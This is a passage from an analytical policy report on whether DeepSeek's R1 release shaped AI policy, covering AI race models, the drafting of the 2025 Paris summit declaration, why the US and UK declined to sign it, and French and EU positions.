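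The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that the team with the highest score is certain to win, and that only the winner's precautions matter. It assumes that teams choose once and cannot make agreements. In the model, more safety always means less speed, so the claim that precautions slow developers down is one of its assumptions.

The model has no government either, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader's government requires a safety level of at least 0.8, the gap is 0.05, and the rival has no such rule. The rival then wins with a safety level just under 0.75, so the leader does lose its lead because of the regulation. But the probability of disaster falls from 90% to about 25%. With an enmity of 0.5, the regulated team's expected payoff is about 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.1 if it had stayed ahead by cutting its precautions. It would be better off without the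 rule only if the enmity were above about 0.93, meaning it considered the rival's success almost as bad as a disaster.

In this example the lead is small, safety slows the leader down and the rival has no rules, yet the leader still gains from regulation. The first three claims in the argument for light rules are therefore not enough without the fourth. The result depends on the numbers. If careless development rarely caused a disaster, the leader would give up its lead for very little benefit under the same rule.

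### What later models changed

Several researchers have replaced the strongest assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. They found that public information is then usually safer than private, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that learn they are close. Public information becomes more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

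A narrow gap can be safer than a wide one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when countries use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in that model lowers the risk between moderately hostile countries but raises it between very hostile ones.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the better model gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits. If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leading company waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, even without a regulator. If the risk is intermediate, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other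 to do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking an informal truce. Armstrong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond fits AI companies better, since they release new models every few months and watch one another closely. Their model also gives a reason for reporting rules like those in Biden's order, although that order had companies report to the government and not to competitors.

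### Is it a race?

All these models assume that the competitors are trying to win the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He says the people who promote its stronger versions are almost all in the West, and many of them benefit from it through investments or lighter regulation. In his view, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is mainly between American companies.

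Transformer's article, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote, cites evidence from Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

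Other evidence points towards rivalry. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Public plans may also omit a government's intentions, and China's internal debates are hard for outsiders to follow. The safest conclusion is that the two countries compete seriously in AI, but there is little evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues still held that view in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

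The American government was not running such a project in January 2025 either. A congressional advisory commission had called for one in November 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) judged that the idea had so far had little influence on military and industrial policy, and that most American politicians wanted only to keep a general technological advantage.

People who describe AI as a race also disagree about the prize. Aschenbrenner meant a technology that would decide who dominates the world. Sacks has said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese. That is a contest for customers, which has no end point, and a country that falls behind can recover. Safety rules are only one of many things that affect it. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, blames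 poorly communicated export controls and trade disputes for driving other countries away from American suppliers.

Talk of a race can also make China less likely to regulate. Trump's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that this opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

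## Did the summit declaration change after the release?

The declaration's passage on AI safety became weaker during drafting, but there is no good evidence that R1 was the reason. In an early draft, participants promised "clear monitoring" of the safety commitments from earlier summits. By 30 January 2025, three days after technology shares fell, that promise had disappeared. Its wording then stayed the same until the summit. DeepSeek had much more effect on what people in Paris talked about than on the declaration.

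### Four tests of influence

Four tests help show whether R1 influenced a government: whether the government's position changed after 20 January, whether it cited R1 as the reason, whether its texts or decisions changed and not just its speeches, and whether another cause explains the change better. A stated reason can mislead because politicians also use new events to defend old decisions, as Sacks did with the repeal of Biden's order.

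Timing alone is especially weak evidence here. China announced an AI investment fund on 19 January, which people saw as a response to tighter American export controls, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). R1's release and Trump's inauguration followed on 20 January, and Stargate on 21 January. A government that changed its mind in late January could have been reacting to any or all of these events. Governments had also known since early November that Trump would return, so they could have started adjusting to his policies more than ten weeks before R1 came out.

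The content of a change to the declaration is better evidence of its cause than the date is. R1 gave governments a reason to write about Chinese competition, cheap models or open-weight models. Trump's return gave them a reason to delete passages his administration would dislike, and Stargate gave them a reason to promise money for data centres. These effects overlap because all three events could make a government keener to compete. But if R1 changed the declaration, the text should contain something that R1 explains better than the other events do.

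### What France wanted before R1

On 26 November 2024, almost two months before R1, France described its plans to the other EU governments in a note. The note, in the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024), already contains much of the later declaration. France wrote that rapid progress in AI "represents a paradigm shift", and the declaration opens with nearly the same words. Without the note, the declaration's opening could look like a reaction to DeepSeek.

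Openness was also a French priority before the success of R1, a model that anyone could download. The declaration mentions a focus on "open AI models", and "open and inclusive AI" was already the first of France's three priorities in November. France wanted a global platform to help countries build their AI capacity, and the declaration announces one. The second priority was environmentally sustainable AI, and the declaration welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. The third was clearer global governance, which the declaration addresses much more vaguely.

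France's list of risks included misinformation, discrimination, malicious use, lack of transparency and the digital divide. It did not include losing control of advanced systems, which the Bletchley declaration had mentioned. The only specific promises in the Paris safety passage are to keep working on information integrity and transparency, both of which were on the November list.

### How the wording changed

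The drafting overlapped with R1's release. On 2 December 2024, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). They discussed drafts from the Commission on 14 January (six days before R1 came out), 21 January (the day after) and 31 January.

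Hersey (2025) reported the promise of monitoring in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, which compared an early draft with the final text two days after the summit. Hersey also reported that the drafters had dropped the work of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The table puts these reports in order with the three complete texts, from Transformer, the Council of the EU and the Prime Minister of Canada.

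| Version | Earlier safety commitments | Network of safety institutes | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reported on 13 December 2024 | Not reported | Would contribute to a new global forum | International consensus expected |
| Early draft, undated | "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | Probably included | Not reported |
| Draft of 30 January 2025 | "we note the voluntary commitments" | Absent | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" |
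| Council copy of 7 February | "we note the voluntary commitments" | Absent | "We have worked towards a mapping" |
| Final text | "we note the voluntary commitments" | Absent | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" |

"Note" is about the weakest verb a diplomatic text can use. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) describes both as neutral terms that express "neither approval nor disapproval". This definition does not formally apply to the Paris declaration, which is not a UN document, but many of the diplomats involved would have known the convention. The same sentence of the declaration "commends" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so the drafters praised the meetings but only acknowledged the promises that companies had made there.

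Monitoring those promises would have taken substantial work. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, called for progress updates, particularly on companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. The final text names neither the report nor the network, and it covers the frameworks only as "voluntary commitments". It also omits the thresholds for severe risk that governments had agreed in Seoul to identify.

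Experts criticised the January draft before the summit began. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Nicolas Moës, who runs the think tank The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

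Very little changed after the January draft. The organisers filled in the number of countries, and the Council's copy has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. The draft and the final text both propose to study AI's effect on jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", with the same missing letter and missing word.

Only one sentence changed, and it was about governance. In the Council's copy, participants claim to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The January draft and the final text instead have a weaker sentence, in which participants take note of discussions elsewhere. Negotiators may have been working with two versions, or they may have changed the sentence and then changed it back. Neither possibility has any obvious connection to DeepSeek.

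The safety passage did not change between 30 January and 6 February, although governments could still have asked for changes. Austria sent comments on 31 January, according to the register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Commission said it had revised the text to reflect governments' comments. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments had voted for the text by 19:09 on 6 February. Italy attached a reservation, but only because it wanted more details about the new AI platform.

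### When did the promise of monitoring disappear?

Hersey did not give a date for the early draft. It was most likely the closing statement that Hersey reported on 13 December 2024, because that also gave the network of safety institutes a role. But it could also have been a later draft, such as those that EU governments discussed on 14 and 21 January. The evidence therefore shows only that the promise disappeared by 30 January, probably after mid-December.

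If the early draft was the December one, negotiators removed the promise in the 48 days before 30 January. R1 had been out for the last ten of those days and front-page news for the last three. For R1 to be the cause, negotiators would have had to react almost immediately to the market fall, or to see the model's political importance in a week when few politicians were discussing it. That is possible, since they could delete a sentence in minutes, but getting many governments to accept the deletion usually takes longer.

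Hersey reported on 4 February that the drafters had scaled back their ambitions "again". He was probably describing cuts that negotiators had already made by 30 January, although the report might suggest new cuts after the market fall. Several details in it match the 30 January text. The drafts he described gave the UN a prominent place, reduced the role of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and named Kigali as the host of a possible next summit. The 30 January text refers repeatedly to UN agreements, mentions the OECD only in a list of existing initiatives, and includes Kigali. The word "again" also implies that the drafters had weakened the text at least once before.

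If the version that EU governments discussed on 14 January only noted the earlier commitments, R1 cannot have caused that change. If it still promised monitoring, the promise was cut in the following 16 days, which included both R1's release and Trump's inauguration, so the cause would remain uncertain.

Neither Hersey nor Transformer quoted an official who connected the wording to DeepSeek. The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on the draft.

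None of the three complete texts mentions a race, and China appears only in the list of signatories. This fits the view that R1 had little influence on the declaration, but it is weak evidence. France wanted China to take part, and China would probably not have signed a statement about the need to beat it. The declaration was also limited to civil uses of AI, so it was unlikely to discuss strategic rivalry.

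### Other reasons for a weak text

The change of president in Washington is one possible explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who disputes the idea of a US-China race, attended the summit and described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He wrote that he had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing, and that he thought the meeting was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities".

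He also mentioned a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If so, the organisers largely ignored the demand, because the final text discusses the UN and the energy impact of AI. Existential risk is missing, but it was already missing on 30 January, and France had not included it among the risks in its November note. The text also kept its language on diversity, inclusion and gender equality, although Transformer had warned that such language might stop the new administration from signing.

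The change of president may better explain why the network of safety institutes is missing. The United States chaired the network, and it was unclear whether the American institute would continue in the same form under Trump. Negotiators who still hoped for an American signature had a reason to leave the network out. This motive is only plausible, and it does not explain why they kept so much else that the administration was likely to dislike.

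The number of countries also made a strong text harder to agree on. Jessica Galissaire, who said she was familiar with this kind of diplomacy, told Euronews (2025) that "identifying the smallest common denominator often leads to a very weak statement". Twenty-eight countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration and about 30 governments took part in Seoul, but 58 countries signed in Paris. Many of them had not been at the earlier summits and had less reason to promise to monitor what companies had agreed to there.

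This explains a vague text better than it explains the deletion of a promise already in a draft. Either some government must have objected to the promise, or the organisers must have decided it was not worth keeping. The French organisers had never prioritised frontier risks, so they may have needed little persuading.

Some observers did not think the modest result was a failure. According to eTrade for all, the summit brought "much-needed clarity" and marked an important change in the world's approach to AI, away from Bletchley's focus on risk. If the organisers also wanted that change, they had reason to weaken the safety passage even without a new Chinese model.

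### What people talked about in Paris

Some commentators thought DeepSeek had changed the summit. *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), published on 6 February by the Washington think tank New America, described policymakers arriving in Paris to find their "carefully crafted agenda upended". It argued that R1 had called into question the assumptions behind digital sovereignty, the effort by countries to control their own technology and data. On the opening day, Hersey (2025) wrote in *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France* that DeepSeek had "shaken the global AI tech order" and that safety was "again less prominent". French officials had spoken to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about attending.

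New America's claim is wrong if "agenda" means the official programme, because France kept to the programme it had set out in its November note. Hersey's own article gave two explanations for safety's small place in the schedule, neither of which depends on R1. Some people thought the summits now covered so many subjects that safety had naturally become a smaller part, while others thought the organisers had pushed it aside.

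Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. He described participants hastily organising their own events in Paris hotels to present companies' safety frameworks and discuss new security threats. Participants discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. But he said the main talking point on the first morning was the leaked declaration, so DeepSeek's releases had not ended all discussion of safety.

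The claim is much more convincing when applied to the general conversation. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, described a significant shift in focus from safety to competition and economic growth. Hersey noticed a new division between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI. An OpenAI executive used those terms at a media briefing to describe competition between the United States and China. R1 made such comparisons easier because many people outside the industry had heard of a Chinese model that could compete with OpenAI's.

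R1's part in this is still hard to separate from the American government's. The day before the summit opened, AP named both in the headline *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025). Hersey listed DeepSeek, Trump's second term and Stargate as the "huge recent talking points" that had helped to draw attention to the meeting. MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025) concluded that competition between countries for investment had shaped the conversations. Stargate explains the talk of investment at least as well as R1 does.

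*The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, blamed the US-China race for a dramatic move away from safety and treated the declaration's lack of substantial safety commitments as a sign of this. The rivalry was much older than R1, so it may well have made governments less interested in safety. But the drafts do not support the idea that excitement about DeepSeek at the summit weakened the declaration, because the safety passage was already final on 30 January.

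Companies meanwhile continued to join the Seoul commitments, which the declaration only noted. On 7 February, the day after EU governments approved the text, MLex reported that Nvidia, the American company Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai were signing up, but DeepSeek was not among them.

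## Did the release change what the United States and Britain did?

R1 did not start the American turn against AI regulation, and nothing suggests that it led Britain to reject the Paris declaration. Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI more than a year before R1 came out. In July 2024, JD Vance, who became his vice-president, had already made one of the main arguments of his Paris speech. Britain's motives are less clear, but none of the reasons its government gave concerned DeepSeek. R1 became more useful as an argument after the summit, when OpenAI cited it in asking for relief from state laws. American officials usually spoke of an AI race in more general terms.

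### What Trump and Vance wanted before R1

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump soon signalled that he would scrap it (Fortune, 2024). At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party adopted the pledge in its platform on 15 July 2024. The party accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and said it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It discussed China in its plans for trade, land purchases and the car industry, but not in its paragraph on AI.

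Trump kept the promise on the day DeepSeek released R1. His second order came three days later, on 23 January, but its language also goes back to the campaign. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presents the order as fulfilling a promise and repeats the phrase about free speech and human flourishing. Neither the fact sheet nor the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions China or DeepSeek.

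The order required agencies to look for anything they had done under Biden's order that might hinder American dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. It also gave officials 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump did not name the policies that were supposedly holding companies back. If his staff had written the order in response to R1, it would probably have at least mentioned foreign models or the cost of training.

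Republicans in Congress had also been arguing for some time that regulation would help China. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked whether strict rules could give an advantage to adversaries with a more lenient approach. "Of course," replied Morgan Reed, who represents small app developers. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, argued that month that regulation would leave the United States behind China in the AI race, according to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Schmitt asked his question just after telling the hearing that private investment in AI was more than twice as high in the United States as in China, so he didn't need evidence of a shrinking lead to make the argument.

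Vance, then a senator from Ohio, took a different view at the hearing. He accepted that AI posed some dangers, such as more believable chatbots that help predators reach children, but he worried that this "legitimate concern" was being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". He said the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and he suspected that such rules would help those companies rather than consumers. Axios (2024) included this view in a summary of his technology policies four days later, on the day Trump chose him as his running mate. Fortune traced Vance's views on AI partly to his ties with people in Silicon Valley who wanted to limit regulation.

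### What Vance said in Paris

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives the whole speech. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and then made four points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be the preferred partner of other countries and businesses.
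2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI must be free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for censorship.
4. AI should make workers more productive and create jobs.

Vance repeated an argument against regulation that he had made in nearly the same form in July 2024. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also objected to what regulation costs small businesses. He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left them with endless legal bills or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users.

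JD Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making American companies remove content and police "so-called misinformation". He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act before R1's release, and the law is not mainly about AI. Vance did not name the AI Act, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier.

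Vance's best-known sentence, from a passage about energy, was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories, and that too many of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. Near the end he softened this a little, saying it did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

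Vance's word "won" implies a race, but he did not claim that the United States was in danger of losing it. He called the country the leader in AI and said it had everything it needed, from chip design to applications. He expected it to attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion he said the world would spend on AI in 2028. He credited this success to "an open regulatory environment", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim two weeks earlier that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies.

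Vance named neither DeepSeek nor China in his speech. He did not cite R1 either, although it would have been an obvious example for anyone who wanted to show that regulation was causing the United States to lose its lead. He explained where American policy was heading by referring to Trump's order of 23 January and the action plan that officials were writing because of it. He ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he described as dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. He said that holding back AI would affect more than "our GDP or the stock market", which is at most a very faint allusion to the January shock.

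Some listeners added the reference to China themselves. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarised part of Vance's first point as an effort to cement America's lead "in the AI race against China", a phrase Vance did not use.

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called Vance's speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration, in a Financial Times report republished by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The American government's position had reversed, but Vance's own had hardly changed since July. His worry about incumbents also had little to do with China. A politician who mainly feared losing to China would have some reason to protect the largest American companies, because they own the most chips. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green pointed out in *The Paris AI Summit*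 that Vance's worry could equally justify action against monopolies, and that he had once called for Google to be broken up.

### Was the "cheap tech" passage about DeepSeek?

Vance came closest to mentioning DeepSeek in a passage on "hostile foreign adversaries". He said they had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to capture foreign data. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He then warned about "cheap tech", such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, that authoritarian regimes had subsidised and exported. He said that any country working with those regimes was chaining itself to "an authoritarian master".

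In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Hallam (2025) followed this passage with a paragraph on R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares, while noting that Vance had not named the Chinese government.

Several details do fit DeepSeek. Its prices were very low and its app was free. Vance ended the passage with the saying "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", which makes sense for a free chatbot but not for cameras and phone networks, which customers pay for. The charge of capturing foreign data recalls Italy's order against the chatbot, and the charge of theft resembles Sacks's accusation of distillation.

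Other details also make it less likely that Vance meant DeepSeek. He said that such behaviour was "hardly new" and that some people in the room had "learned from experience", which can't refer to a model released three weeks before. American officials had been warning allies about Chinese 5G equipment since Trump's first term. "Heavily subsidized" is also an odd description of DeepSeek, because its known funding came from a hedge fund.

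Vance was probably repeating an established warning about Chinese technology, knowing that many listeners would now think of DeepSeek. Even if he meant DeepSeek, the warning was about whose technology other countries should use, and he did not connect it to his case against regulation. R1 may therefore have influenced how he promoted American products, but the warning is not evidence that R1 influenced his views on AI rules.

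### Why the United States did not sign

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that the language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The declaration made stronger international cooperation on AI governance one of its priorities. CSIS also mentioned reports that the Americans objected to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

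All these objections match what the administration was doing in other areas. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. In an AI order three days later, he demanded systems free from "engineered social agendas". None of the reported objections concerned China, cheap models or open weights. The Financial Times mentioned R1 in its report, but as its own background on the race with China, not as an official's remark.

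UnHerd's account of how R1 could have mattered is not very convincing. It argued that DeepSeek had left Americans unsure about the state of the AI industry, so the administration may have thought it unwise to commit to any firm position. But the declaration was not binding, so a government that was unsure of its policy could have signed it with little risk. Vance also did not sound unsure, since he had just presented a four-point policy.

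The refusal was a change, because the United States had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. But a new president had since taken office, and he had campaigned against his predecessor's approach to AI. His administration would very likely have disliked the same passages even if DeepSeek had never released R1.

### Why Britain did not sign

Britain's refusal was more surprising because Britain had started the series of summits. Its government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It also said it had signed other agreements in Paris, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025)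 reports that Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security".

These criticisms were accurate. On governance, the participants had done little more than note discussions elsewhere, and a text limited to civil uses of AI would inevitably leave out much of national security. But the criticisms don't fully explain the decision not to sign, since a government can sign a weak statement and then ask for a better one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, found it hard to pinpoint exactly what the government disagreed with.

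A person close to the British government gave the Financial Times almost the opposite explanation, suggesting that the wording was "too restrictive". The explanations could both be true if the text was vague about governance and restrictive about something else, but the government did not publicly identify a restrictive passage. The objection may have concerned energy. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal and questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for power.

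Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change gives some support to the security explanation, but it also fits the other one, because the new name would have pleased an American administration that disliked talk of safety. CSIS heard widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too.

If the British concern about security was really about China, R1 might have contributed to it. Hallam hinted at this in a heading that described a veiled warning about China from Vance "and possibly the UK". Little else supports the idea. The spokesmen journalists quoted did not mention China, and Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023.

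Britain had also begun to emphasise growth before R1 came out. On 13 January, a week before the release, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included AI Growth Zones, areas where it would make data centres easier to build. BusinessCloud described the Labour government as having "ditched the cautious approach" and put AI at the centre of its plans for growth. R1 cannot have caused the plan, although it could have made ministers more determined to carry it out.

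### Was London following Washington?

Many commentators thought Britain had followed the United States. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US". It also said it was not aware of the American reasons, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. These denials prove little, because the government was unlikely to admit following another country's lead.

Britain had a clear motive for staying close to Washington. Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. UnHerd wrote that Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration was probably linked to a possible deal to avoid tariffs. UKAI was pleased that British companies could still work closely with "US partners".

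Other evidence suggests the reasons were domestic. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, from Queen Mary University of London, casts doubt on the "undeniably convenient narrative" about tariffs and points instead to the government's existing AI policy. CSIS and the Law Gazette both stressed that the two countries appeared to have very different reasons. Britain complained that the declaration did too little, while the Americans reportedly thought it went too far.

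Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, represented Britain in Paris in place of Prime Minister Keir Starmer. He had not adopted the American position on regulation. On 10 February he still planned to make testing of AI models mandatory and would not soften Britain's online safety rules, according to a Times article that Storyfa reproduced as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. Vance criticised rules of that kind the next day.

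Tasioulas and colleagues accepted both explanations. They thought Britain wanted to align itself with the United States and already preferred lighter AI rules than the EU. This seems the most likely account. A spokesman said in The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* that Britain had "worked with the French throughout this process", so the text is unlikely to have surprised the government. Britain's objections alone would probably not have justified embarrassing the French hosts over a non-binding document. Once the Americans had decided to stay out, though, signing would have meant siding with the EU and China against Washington over a text the government did not value much.

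Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, warned that the decision risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Each of these accounts could explain why the government accepted that risk even if R1 had not been released.

### Who used DeepSeek as an argument afterwards?

After the summit, people who wanted lighter AI rules in the United States kept warning about losing the race. In the main examples from the following year, OpenAI named DeepSeek, while the administration spoke more generally of a race or of American dominance.

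| Date | Source of the argument | What it supported | How it described the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI's submission to the White House | Relief from state AI laws | DeepSeek as evidence of a small and shrinking lead |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Less regulation and faster construction | A race for global dominance |
| December 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws | Weaker state laws | Global AI dominance |
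| January 2026 | Sacks at Davos | Fewer state laws, no halt to data centres | A race, with China as the more optimistic country |

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, for which the government accepted comments until 15 March 2025, came closest to repeating what Sacks had written on 27 January. In it, OpenAI used R1 to argue both that the United States had only a small lead and that American companies needed lighter rules. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this argument because it was subject to the state laws and competed directly with DeepSeek.

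People who discussed the plan drew different lessons from DeepSeek. The Lexington Institute, which supported Trump's repeal of Biden's order, mentioned DeepSeek among the things the plan would have to address. It cited R1 as a reason to doubt export controls rather than as evidence that regulation had slowed American companies.

The AI race had become a standard theme in Congress by the spring. Cruz argued for light regulation at a Senate hearing on 8 May called "Winning the AI Race". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported him, saying that American leadership required "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation". It cited the growth of online shopping under light internet rules rather than a Chinese model. Cruz had been making the China argument since at least July 2024, so he did not get it from R1.

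At the 21 May House hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed" (Thierer, 2025). The next day the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Warnings about the race had evidently not persuaded even most Republican senators that states should stop regulating AI.

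The AI Action Plan followed later that month. Mintz had expected Vance's four priorities to shape it, and its case against regulation resembles his in being about American leadership in general rather than any particular Chinese model. R1 more plausibly influenced two other parts of the plan. One called for government tests of Chinese models, which led to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September. The other encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models, which had become more urgent once a Chinese one was popular worldwide.

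Trump returned to the state laws in December 2025 with an executive order intended to weaken them. Bove quotes its argument that global AI dominance required American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". His order of 23 January had the same aim but concerned a different set of rules.

Sacks defended this policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos a month later. He feared the United States could lose the race if the states passed "1,200 different AI laws", and he criticised Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. His evidence about China came from a survey published by Stanford, in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States considered AI more beneficial than harmful. In Bove's article, the journalist, not Sacks, brought up DeepSeek to explain why supporters of deregulation thought China was close behind.

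The survey does not cover whether state laws slow companies down. Some Republicans remained unconvinced. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had called the month before for more limits on building data centres.

The American measures easiest to trace to R1 were restrictions. One was Hawley's bill against cooperation with China on AI. DIGIT also reported at the time of the Paris summit that American lawmakers were considering a ban on DeepSeek, which they would have had little reason to propose without its sudden popularity.

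## Did it change the position of France and the European Union?

R1 probably mattered more in France and the EU than in Washington or London, though mainly by changing how people rated Europe's chances. President Emmanuel Macron had attacked the EU's AI rules more than a year before the release, and Brussels was turning towards competitiveness by autumn 2024. In Paris, French and EU leaders justified their plans mostly by Europe's need to compete. Macron also compared his investments with Stargate, but neither he nor Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, mentioned DeepSeek in their main speeches. Most of the money they announced was for big data centres, although many people had concluded from R1 that a good model might need fewer chips.

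### What France and the EU wanted before R1

Long before DeepSeek became famous, Macron was saying that Europe was behind in AI. In June 2023 he said at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that Europe was "too far behind in terms of innovation" (Corbet, 2023, *France's Macron wants to boost AI*, AP). He also complained that it was "regulating too slowly". At that point he wanted rules, provided they came soon and did not hold companies back.

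By the end of 2023, Macron had turned against the AI Act. In November, while the EU was still negotiating the law, he asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive" and covered the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The distinction mattered to Mistral, a Paris start-up that builds language models and competes with OpenAI. If the law covered only uses, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would have duties, but the model's developer would have few.

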